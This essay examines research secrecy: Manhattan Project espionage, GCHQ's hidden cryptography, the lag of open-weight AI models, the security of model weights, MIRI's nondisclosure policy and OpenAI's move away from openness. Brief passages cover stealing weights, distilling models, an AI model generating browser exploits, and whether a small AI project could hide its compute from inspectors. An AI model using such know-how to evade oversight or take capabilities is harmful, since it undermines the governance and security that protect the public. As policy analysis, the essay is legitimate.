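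On 22 April 1939, *Nature* printed an estimate by Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team that each split uranium nucleus releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. By then Fermi and Szilard had given up on secrecy and let their own papers appear.

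The war made physicists more willing to keep secrets. Early in 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, also asked. Later that year, German physicists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and turned to deuterium, which they never got enough of.

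That June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection with bombs. Protests against their paper helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, to set up a committee that vetted American papers on fission. Breit told journal editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks, American physicists were censoring themselves completely, with no order from the government. Researchers at Berkeley discovered plutonium itself that winter, but the *Physical Review* did not publish the details until after the war, as Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*.

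The benefit is uncertain. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study by Katja Grace, who concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project was far behind for other reasons. The carbon figure is the best evidence that withholding one number can delay a rival. Even in that case, secrecy worked only because the Germans made a mistake that a more careful measurement would have corrected.

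### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, kept its purpose from most of Congress. Officials at first diverted money from other budgets. In 1944 they needed $800 million more, and congressional leaders hid it in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". The reporter Catie Edmondson says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight legislators knew. When one of them told a journalist, the Speaker of the House persuaded the journalist not to write about it.

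The project also kept its secrets from Germany and Japan. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history, records no successful spy from either country. The Soviet Union did much better. Its intelligence service heard of British and American discussions about a bomb in September 1941, and it later had several sources inside the project:

- **Klaus Fuchs**, a physicist, passed on detailed bomb designs from Los Alamos and the theory of gaseous diffusion, a process for separating the kind of uranium that bombs need.
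- **Theodore Hall**, another Los Alamos physicist, supplied data on implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core. His reports helped to confirm Fuchs's.
- **David Greenglass**, an army machinist, gave sketches of the moulds for those explosives.
- **Allan Nunn May**, a physicist who worked in Canada, handed over samples of uranium and a report on what he knew of the project.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design almost identical to that of the first American one. OSTI estimates that spying saved the Soviets at least 12 to 18 months. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put the minimum at 18 months.

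Some of that saving came from knowing what to skip. The United States had built three plants to separate uranium, each using a different process, because nobody knew which would work best. Gaseous diffusion turned out to be far better, and Fuchs had worked on it. A developer that learns which of several approaches to AI succeeded could save a lot of time in the same way, even without seeing any code.

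Despite Soviet spying, the United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union. Without the spying, the lead might have been five and a half years or more. Even with stolen information, the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and factories. An AI project has less of this protection, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the finished model.

American officials didn't know how much they had lost. According to the historian Houghton, the consensus put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953. Fuchs had begun spying in late 1941 and didn't confess until January 1950. A group that believes its secret is safe may therefore be relying on a lead it has already lost.

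The losses happened despite a large security effort. An official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) counts over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. But American officials had accepted Britain's assurance that Fuchs was trustworthy without checking it themselves. Britain was a weak point more generally. Soviet atomic spies had most of their successes there for a couple of years, according to the Nuclear Museum.

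Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none of them knew the others were spying. Most of the spies volunteered out of political conviction, not for money. This should worry a charity, which recruits people for their ideals. An employee who came to think that the public had a right to the design, or that another group would use it better, might give it away.

### Staff who leave

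Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada and Britain, disappeared behind the Iron Curtain with his family in 1950. The Joint Committee didn't know whether he had been a spy, but thought the consequences were the same either way, since the Soviet Union now had everything he could remember.

Researchers often move between AI companies without any wrongdoing. Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Confidentiality agreements can stop former employees from handing over documents, but those employees still remember which experiments failed. California, where many of the leading companies are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid people from working for a competitor.

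Some employees take confidential files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China.

Secrecy can give scientists a reason to leave, because they build careers on publications. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back their papers. A charity would have to find that money while competing with companies that already pay much more.

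### Clues in published work

A group can reveal that it has a secret if it stops publishing. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin to warn of the danger of an atomic bomb, after noticing that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become scarce. If an AI laboratory publishes on a subject for years and then stops, competitors may guess that it has found something.

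Announcing a result also shows that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the method and most of the reasoning secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with its weights and a paper explaining how it worked. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 came 130 days after the first closed model with the same score.

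AI is making this kind of detective work cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, worked backwards from the fixes to produce functioning attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. A charity that published a warning about a dangerous training method would have to consider whether an AI could reconstruct the method from the warning.

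If outsiders can send questions to a model, they can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi judges that distillation from Anthropic's Claude explains some, but nowhere near all, of the ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. A non-profit could prevent distillation by not offering its model to the public.

### An invention that GCHQ kept secret

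Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages normally had to share a secret key first. In January 1970, James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ wrote a paper arguing that this wasn't necessary, but he had no practical method for avoiding it.

Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at the agency, found one in 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the original primes, and nobody at the time knew a fast way to work them out. In 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others might be tapping. Cryptographers outside the agency soon made the same discoveries:

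| Discovery | In secret at GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key, in principle | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| A practical method using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 3 to 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |

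GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. But others had published the same ideas two decades earlier, so the secrecy had given the agency a lead of less than seven years.

GCHQ gained little from its lead in public-key cryptography. The computers of the early 1970s were too slow to make the method convenient, and the agency did not use it much. Secrecy may have denied other governments a useful tool for a few years, but it also meant that Britain lost the credit for the invention and the chance to build an industry on it. Many researchers tried to break the public version, and their failures gave banks and online shops a reason to trust it.

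Few people outside governments worked on cryptography at the time, yet they needed only a few years to make the same discovery. Many more researchers work on similar problems in AI, so rediscovery may be faster. Nuclear physics also had many researchers working on similar problems. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor was possible with the right material to slow the neutrons, and none of them published it. An AI discovery may stay secret longer if making it takes expensive experiments.

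### How far do open-weight models trail?

Advocates of closed development have asked for a lead of one to two years, to give the leading group time to make its system safe. The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a lead now lasts.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a combined set of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months in the first part of the year.

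Open-weight models are further behind closed ones in hacking. Epoch AI reported in October that the best open-weight model matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not.

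All of these figures are under a year, but they don't measure leaks. An open-weight developer can catch up through its own research, published papers, distillation, more computing power, new staff or theft, and the figures don't distinguish between these. If a closed company invents a secret algorithm and a competitor matches its scores four months later using a different one, the lag is four months even though the secret hasn't leaked. A thief might also steal an algorithm but lack the computers to use it, in which case the theft wouldn't affect the figures.

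The comparison also starts from a closed model's public release, but as Raschka points out, the company may have reached the same score earlier in private. If it tested the model for six months before release, a three-month public lag would mean a real lead of nine months. However, a closed developer's nearest rival is often another closed developer, which may be only weeks behind.

### Can anyone protect the weights?

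Two well-known leaks of model weights involved no hacking, because the companies had already given copies to people they couldn't control. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

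Governments are much more capable attackers. In 2024, researchers at the think tank RAND proposed five levels of security for weights, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They thought AI companies could not reach that level without help from national security agencies. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, it aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but did not promise to stop a state programme that specifically targeted the company.

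Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a bleaker account to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. Security staff at AI companies had told him that the Chinese government had probably already got into their systems and could take what it really wanted. The staff saw their job as making theft difficult and annoying. This is second-hand testimony from unnamed people, and it is more than a year old. But it fits the limits that Anthropic set on its own promise, and companies in a race have a strong reason to avoid security measures that would slow their researchers.

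A small charity has some advantages in keeping a secret. Lantern, the imaginary charity with twenty researchers, has no customers, so it doesn't need to connect its model to the internet. It can accept slower work in return for better security. It also has fewer people who might leak. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance per year of giving the secret away, independently of the others. With twenty people, the chance of at least one leak over three years would be 26%. A company with 2,000 people with access would almost certainly have a leak in the first year.

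A company can divide its secrets so that most employees know only a small part, but in a team of twenty, nearly everyone is likely to know the main idea. A foreign intelligence service would need to recruit only one of them. Los Alamos had investigators and guards that Lantern couldn't afford, and Klaus Fuchs still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

Lantern's best protection might be that nobody thinks it is worth stealing from. It would lose this protection as soon as a rival suspected that its approach worked, which is when its secret would matter most. Weaker attackers are also catching up. If open-weight models trail the leading closed models by about half a year at hacking, criminals can soon download models with much of the same skill and run them without the developer's safeguards. Lantern would have to pay for defenses against them from the same budget as its research.

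### Hiding a large computing cluster

The Manhattan Project employed tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which was hard to conceal even in wartime. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who liked to inspect military sites for waste, grew suspicious because the army would not let him visit. He kept asking until the White House approved a tour in 1945.

Large AI clusters are similarly hard to hide. A modern AI chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore need 140 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 115,000 American homes. Its owner would need a grid connection, building permits and a great deal of cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite photographs. The chipmakers would also know who had bought the chips. A government might disguise all this, but a non-profit would find it very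 difficult.

A cluster of 1,000 chips would use about as much power as a large office building and could sit unnoticed in a rented hall. Kokotajlo argues that inspectors enforcing an international agreement could tolerate some hidden clusters this size, because if they tracked the great majority of the world's chips, the rest would be too few to pose a serious threat. That argument is weaker if somebody finds a much more efficient way to train AI, which is what a small secret project would be hoping for.

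Kokotajlo thinks it would be fairly easy to learn where chips are and whether they are switched on, but that telling training from ordinary use needs more research. A charity could therefore hide its design more easily than the scale of its work. If it rented its computers from a cloud company, as a small group probably would, that company would know how much computing the charity used and when its needs suddenly grew. The company would also physically control the machines that held the weights.

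## What happened when MIRI stopped publishing by default?

The closest thing to a real trial of secret AI research by a charity began in 2018, when MIRI stopped publishing most of its results. MIRI was doing alignment research that it hoped other developers would use to build AGI safely, and was not building AGI itself. The work was mostly mathematics and experimental software, so MIRI had no large computing cluster to hide. Its record reveals little about whether a secretive charity could build advanced AI, but a lot about how such a charity deals with staff, donors and critics who can't see its results.

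### The research MIRI kept private

In 2017 MIRI started a new research programme alongside its older mathematical work. Nate Soares, then its executive director, described the programme's aims but withheld the technical details (Soares 2018). Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a system's parameters to improve its results. MIRI thought AGI built this way would be too opaque to align, so it looked for an equally general method that people could understand. Its staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language that suits mathematical reasoning about programs.

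Soares called the goal "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, which confused him at ten and had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he had learned concepts from later mathematicians that cleared up the confusion. He thought AI researchers were still confused about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal.

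This kind of progress is hard to measure. Soares admitted that MIRI had to judge its work mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations, and that most outsiders would expect the work to have no practical use. Karnofsky had asked MIRI in 2011 for a test other than its own intuitions, and the new programme offered little of that kind, even to people who could see all of it.

### Five reasons for secrecy

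Under the nondisclosed-by-default policy, MIRI would still release some results, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares gave five reasons for keeping the rest private:

- **Haste.** MIRI wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction as quickly as it could.
- **Half-formed ideas.** Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought MIRI was still at the notebook stage, and that few outsiders would benefit from reading its notes.
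- **Focus.** Researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain their intuitions to a wide audience.
- **Fear of speeding up AI.** An insight into alignment might also help people build more capable systems, and researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this.
- **Judging later.** Staff could share an idea with colleagues first and decide afterwards whether it was safe to publish.

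Researchers have reason not to spend time writing papers if they want to move quickly or stay focused, or if their ideas are half-formed. These reasons apply equally to harmless research. Only the possibility of danger explains why an interested visitor shouldn't read their notes.

Soares illustrated the danger with two comparisons. In the harmless case, MIRI's discoveries would resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if an input lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. This method guarantees a limit on the error but does not make the calculation faster, so its discoverer could publish it without any risk of speeding up AI. If alignment research produced ideas like this, MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible.

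In the worrying case, the discoveries would resemble probability theory. It was central to how researchers invented machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. Soares thought a good theory of how to aim an AI might also lead indirectly to more powerful AI, perhaps five or ten years later. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind of idea they had, he wanted to delay publication, possibly for a long time.

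He acknowledged that this danger would matter less if existing methods were already close to producing AGI, because people would have little time to turn MIRI's ideas into a new kind of AI. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

The claim that secrecy frees people to think rested on MIRI's own experience. Its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported that their discussions ranged more widely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside the group. The claim is plausible, but these reports are weak evidence for it. MIRI later acknowledged that much of the retreats' energy presumably comes from their novelty and short length, and people who feel more creative don't necessarily produce better research.

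### The expected price

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial costs:

- **Hiring.** MIRI would have fewer chances to work with outsiders and find out who would make a good colleague.
- **Other people's progress.** Researchers elsewhere could not build on MIRI's latest ideas.
- **Feedback.** Visitors and distant colleagues could not comment on work they hadn't seen.
- **Funding.** Donors would find it harder to tell whether the research deserved their money.
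- **Overhead.** Keeping secrets takes effort and strains relationships.

He planned to offset some of the difficulty secrecy would cause in hiring. He was not very worried about slowing other people down, because few seemed to be getting much from MIRI's papers. He expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it had more money and thought other groups could handle outreach. On balance, he predicted that secrecy would speed up its research considerably.

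Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing AI research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios it was useful for somebody to try this, if only to generate data about the consequences.

MIRI's supporters had mixed feelings. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Ben Pace thought the policy was sensible for a group that cared only about research progress, but very bad for building the field. A student planning a dissertation on related problems worried about spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another commenter pointed out that future recruits learn the subject by reading existing work, and suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

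Donors had the more basic problem of deciding whether to fund work they couldn't see. One donor, who reviewed the field's charities every year, wrote that December that funding people who say their work is important and must be secret invites charlatans, but refusing to fund them pressures honest researchers to publish dangerous ideas. A charity might have nothing to show because it had failed, because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. MIRI had withheld one result in 2010 and, as far as the reviewer knew, had never released it. The reviewer suggested that everyone might have forgotten about it.

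The reviewer considered letting major donors read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. If MIRI was already doing this, it had not told the reviewer. This could work, but small donors would have to trust the large ones, who might be friends with the people they were assessing.

### An abandoned scorecard

MIRI had a way for outsiders to check its progress, and secrecy made it much less useful. Scott Garrabrant, who led its older programme on the theory of reasoning and decision-making, had predicted how much progress it would make in 2018. He used a scale on which 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest. In its review of the year, MIRI set his predictions beside his scores for the work it had published:

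| Research area | Predicted progress | Progress in published work |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent should make decisions | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent can safely hand power to another | 2 | 1 |
| How to stop parts of a system from working against the whole | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work fell short of Garrabrant's predictions in three areas and exceeded them in none. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than he expected, so it warned that the scores were a poor guide to its overall progress. MIRI then stopped making such predictions because it couldn't foresee what it would publish in 2019.

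MIRI could have kept the scorecard without revealing any secrets. Garrabrant could have predicted progress on all the research, public and private, and an outsider sworn to secrecy could have scored the actual progress at the end of the year.

### The project fails

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the programme but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) announced that its leaders were giving up on the programme as their main focus. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep working mainly on it. He wasn't sure why, and named three possible causes:

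- MIRI had carried out the idea badly.
- The problem was inherently too hard.
- The theory behind the project was wrong.

The project was in trouble partly because it was slow. MIRI believed that AGI might arrive fairly soon, so it preferred to switch to a project that might finish in time. Some staff left because the new direction did not suit their skills. Others tried to rescue the old research or moved on to different experiments. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory.

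Other researchers would benefit from knowing which explanation was right. If the theory was wrong, they could avoid it, and publishing it would probably do little harm. If MIRI only executed it badly, a better team might succeed, so the details would be more useful but also more dangerous. But outsiders could not learn much from Soares's one-sentence description of the failed approach as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent.

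MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure. No outsider could have exposed it, and a less honest group could have kept reporting steady progress for years. MIRI also told donors that it would not hold a fundraiser that winter, because it had enough money and wanted to make its case once its plans were clearer.

### Who paid for it

Soares had feared that secrecy would put donors off. If it did, a few large gifts more than made up for the loss:

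| Year | Raised | Spent | Main donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Just over $5.1 million | $3.75 million | Open Philanthropy, $1.4 million; an anonymous Ethereum investor, $1.02 million; the Long-Term Future Fund, $529,000 |
| 2020 | About $6.4 million by December | About $7.7 million | Open Philanthropy, $4.38 million; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $903,000 |
| 2021 | At least $19.9 million | $6 million to $7.5 million planned | An anonymous cryptocurrency investor, $15.6 million; Vitalik Buterin, $4.4 million |

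Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplied more than two-thirds of what MIRI had raised in 2020. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. MIRI announced the two 2021 gifts in May of that year, five months after admitting that its main project had failed. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists all three donors as having each given at least $500,000.

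MIRI later said it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020. It therefore spent roughly $17 million to $19 million from 2018 to 2020. That total also covers public research, workshops, recruitment and a new office, so it is only an upper limit on the cost of the secret programme.

The number of donors fell by 16% in 2018, to 637, but secrecy probably had little to do with it, because MIRI announced the policy only in late November and a cryptocurrency boom had made 2017 an unusually good year. The later figures suggest that a secretive charity can raise enough for a few dozen researchers if a handful of rich people trust it. They are much weaker evidence that it would spend the money well, since most of those people could not have seen the work they were funding.

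### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) is the fullest public criticism by a former employee. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation with close ties to MIRI. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She left before it announced the policy, but many of her colleagues were already working on secret projects.

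According to Taylor, managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since a truthful answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were instead to describe their work to an executive, who could introduce people with similar projects. Taylor also says that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, arguing that discussing the subject might make AGI arrive sooner. She had a severe mental health crisis in October 2017, and thought it was partly due to being encouraged to believe that an ordinary blog post could help destroy the world.

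Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood in some of the conversations she described. He said, for example, that he had offered a plan for using AGI as his best current idea, without much confidence that it would work. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, argued that a separate social circle had more to do with Taylor's illness than MIRI did, though he said he lacked hard evidence for parts of his account. Taylor answered him in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Outsiders can't settle what caused one person's illness, and it would be unfair to judge the policy by it.

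Other readers defended the rule about colleagues' projects. One pointed out that people who do classified work for governments routinely follow similar rules. Another argued that a group needs such rules before it discovers anything dangerous, because afterward it may be too late to introduce them. These are good reasons to have some rules. But a government laboratory usually has formal complaint procedures and outside inspectors, and a small charity may have neither. An employee who thinks the charity has become too secretive may be able to complain only to the people who imposed the secrecy.

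If the rule survived into 2018, it would also have worked against the new policy. Soares wanted researchers to share ideas freely with colleagues and worry about the danger only before telling outsiders. Researchers who can't ask what their colleagues are doing lose much of the benefit of that freedom, and may waste time on a problem that a colleague has already solved.

### From private research to public campaigning

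In 2022 MIRI began to release more of its thinking, including Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), a document from 2017 on what a trustworthy AGI project would need. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the comments that staff had wanted to publish it for years but had never managed a revision they liked. They were now less confident that they knew the best way forward, and thought humanity's chances would improve if more people discussed the problem candidly. Soares and Yudkowsky also had more time to write because they were no longer focused on alignment research.

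Bensinger said both men felt that their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. He hoped hundreds of people would try hundreds of approaches, so the field could move to whichever worked best. Most of them would have to publish for the others to learn from their failures. In 2018, by contrast, Soares had argued that conceptual breakthroughs often come from small groups, and that MIRI should concentrate on making one.

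MIRI announced a new strategy in January 2024. It now thought that alignment research, its own included, had gone far too slowly to prevent a disaster, and that governments would have to stop the development of superintelligence. To persuade governments, MIRI had to explain itself, so its main work became public. Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025.

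In December 2025, MIRI had about seven people working on communications and a separate governance team, which had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). It still supported a small amount of alignment research and planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, slightly more than in its most secretive years. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Because most of the work donors now fund is public, we can no longer infer much from MIRI's funding about how they regard secret research.

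### Did secrecy cause the failure?

Secrecy may have caused the project to fail, hidden a failure that had other causes, or made no difference. There is some evidence for each, but none of it is strong.

MIRI had predicted that secrecy would lose it potential recruits and feedback, and either loss could make a research project fail. In 2022 Bensinger said that MIRI's main shortages were people with promising new ideas and executives who could run large projects on their own. But such people are rare everywhere, and MIRI had struggled to find suitable researchers even when it published most of its work.

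Outsiders might have noticed a flaw earlier. In 2018 Charlie Steiner, working only from MIRI's brief public description, argued in a comment on Bensinger's post that any system that can recognise cats has to be very complicated, so building it differently might not make it much easier to understand. If this was the problem, a few critics with access to the details might have saved MIRI two years. But MIRI may just as well have had a good answer that it couldn't publish.

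The project may also have been bound to fail, since most attempts to replace the foundations of a science do, whether or not the researchers publish. MIRI's leaders came to think that its more public theoretical work was also moving too slowly, which suggests that secrecy was not the main problem. But the comparison is imperfect because MIRI had kept much of that work private too.

The benefits are just as hard to judge, because nobody outside MIRI knows whether it discovered anything that would have made AI more powerful. Since 2018, progress towards AGI has come mostly from larger neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method MIRI was trying to replace. By Soares's reasoning, this makes MIRI's ideas less likely to have mattered to other developers. The policy may have guarded against a danger that never arose, although he couldn't have known that when he adopted it.

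In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a reader asked for a list of MIRI's recent projects and their costs. For work too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested giving the type of project, the hours spent on it, and whether it was still going. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, replied that secrecy was not the main reason there was no such list. He said MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one in detail, and he accepted that donors who wanted something more definite should give less.

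Sabien also said that one large research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. He dated it to 2020 and 2021, when MIRI was already giving up on the programme it had begun in 2017. It is unclear whether he and Soares meant the same project.

The reader's suggested list would have cleared that up without revealing any research, but it would not have shown whether the bet was good or which of Soares's three explanations was correct. To show that, MIRI would have had to let a few independent experts read the private work and publish their conclusions, ideally in 2019, while there was still time to act on them.

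## Why did OpenAI give up openness and the purely non-profit form?

MIRI stayed a charity throughout its secretive years, and its research was cheap enough for a few donors to fund. OpenAI, which wanted to build AGI itself, began in 2015 as a charity that meant to publish most of its work. By 2023 it was selling access to models whose designs it kept secret, through a company whose investors hoped for a profit. Becoming a company gave OpenAI a reason for secrecy, since competitors can copy whatever a company publishes, but the founders' emails show that they had planned to become less open about eighteen months before they decided that they needed investors.

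### The promises of 2015

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, includes the certificate of incorporation from 8 December 2015. The certificate makes only a weak promise of openness, that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves the decision to the directors. Its promises about money are much firmer. They commit OpenAI's property irrevocably to its charitable purposes and forbid using it to enrich any private person. If OpenAI closes, whatever remains must go to another charity or to a government.

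Three days later, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to publish everything. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced a version of the announcement in which OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's own website has only "as possible". If the longer wording is the original, then from its first day OpenAI reserved the right to withhold dangerous work.

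Despite OpenAI's public image of openness, its founders had already discussed such limits in private. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, drawn from court documents and OpenAI's own posts, shows that in June 2015 Altman told Musk they would keep discussing which work to open-source. He suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide what that meant in unclear cases. In November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

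### Openness as a recruiting tool

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk the Slate Star Codex essay against making AI open and warned that OpenAI's approach might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within an hour and accepted the essay's argument that publishing everything would be dangerous if there was a hard takeoff.

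Sutskever wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI badly needed help with recruitment. On the day it launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and the next day OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000, to $275,000. One researcher OpenAI wanted was earning about $765,000 a year at Google, mostly in shares. As a charity, OpenAI had no shares of its own to give, although its founding staff received some in Y Combinator, a start-up investor. It could offer the freedom to publish, which many academics wanted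 and which cost OpenAI very little.

The founders were partly open about their plan. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft reply to a magazine's fact-checker that giving away research was best for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI gave no such warning in the registration form that reached California's regulator in August 2017, which said that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities". That wording may have come from an older application, but anyone who relied on it would not have known that OpenAI's research director expected to stop sharing the science.

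### The bill for computing power

In February 2016 Sutskever still thought that AI mainly lacked key ideas, which come from top people, and that large computer clusters were useful but less important. The Singularity Institute and Hibbard had both made much the same assumption. If it had been right, a charity could have competed by hiring well.

Sutskever changed his mind while OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2. Until then, a rich laboratory could run more experiments than a poor one, but it couldn't run a single large experiment much faster. By June 2017 engineers had learned to combine hundreds of chips, so an experiment could be a hundred times bigger and take about as long. Sutskever estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to compete. In July he asked for 5,000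 graphics chips to replace OpenAI's 600.

The founders' estimates of the money they needed rose accordingly:

| Date | Sum | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | $100 million | Altman and Brockman's original fundraising plan |
| December 2015 | $1 billion | The donors' commitments, as OpenAI announced them |
| July 2017 | Up to $18 million | Buying and running a larger cluster for a year |
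| July 2017 | Under $10 billion | Sutskever's estimate of the hardware AGI would need |
| November 2017 | Up to $150 million | Brockman's estimate of OpenAI's needs in 2018 |
| December 2018 | Billions a year | Musk's estimate of what it would take to matter |

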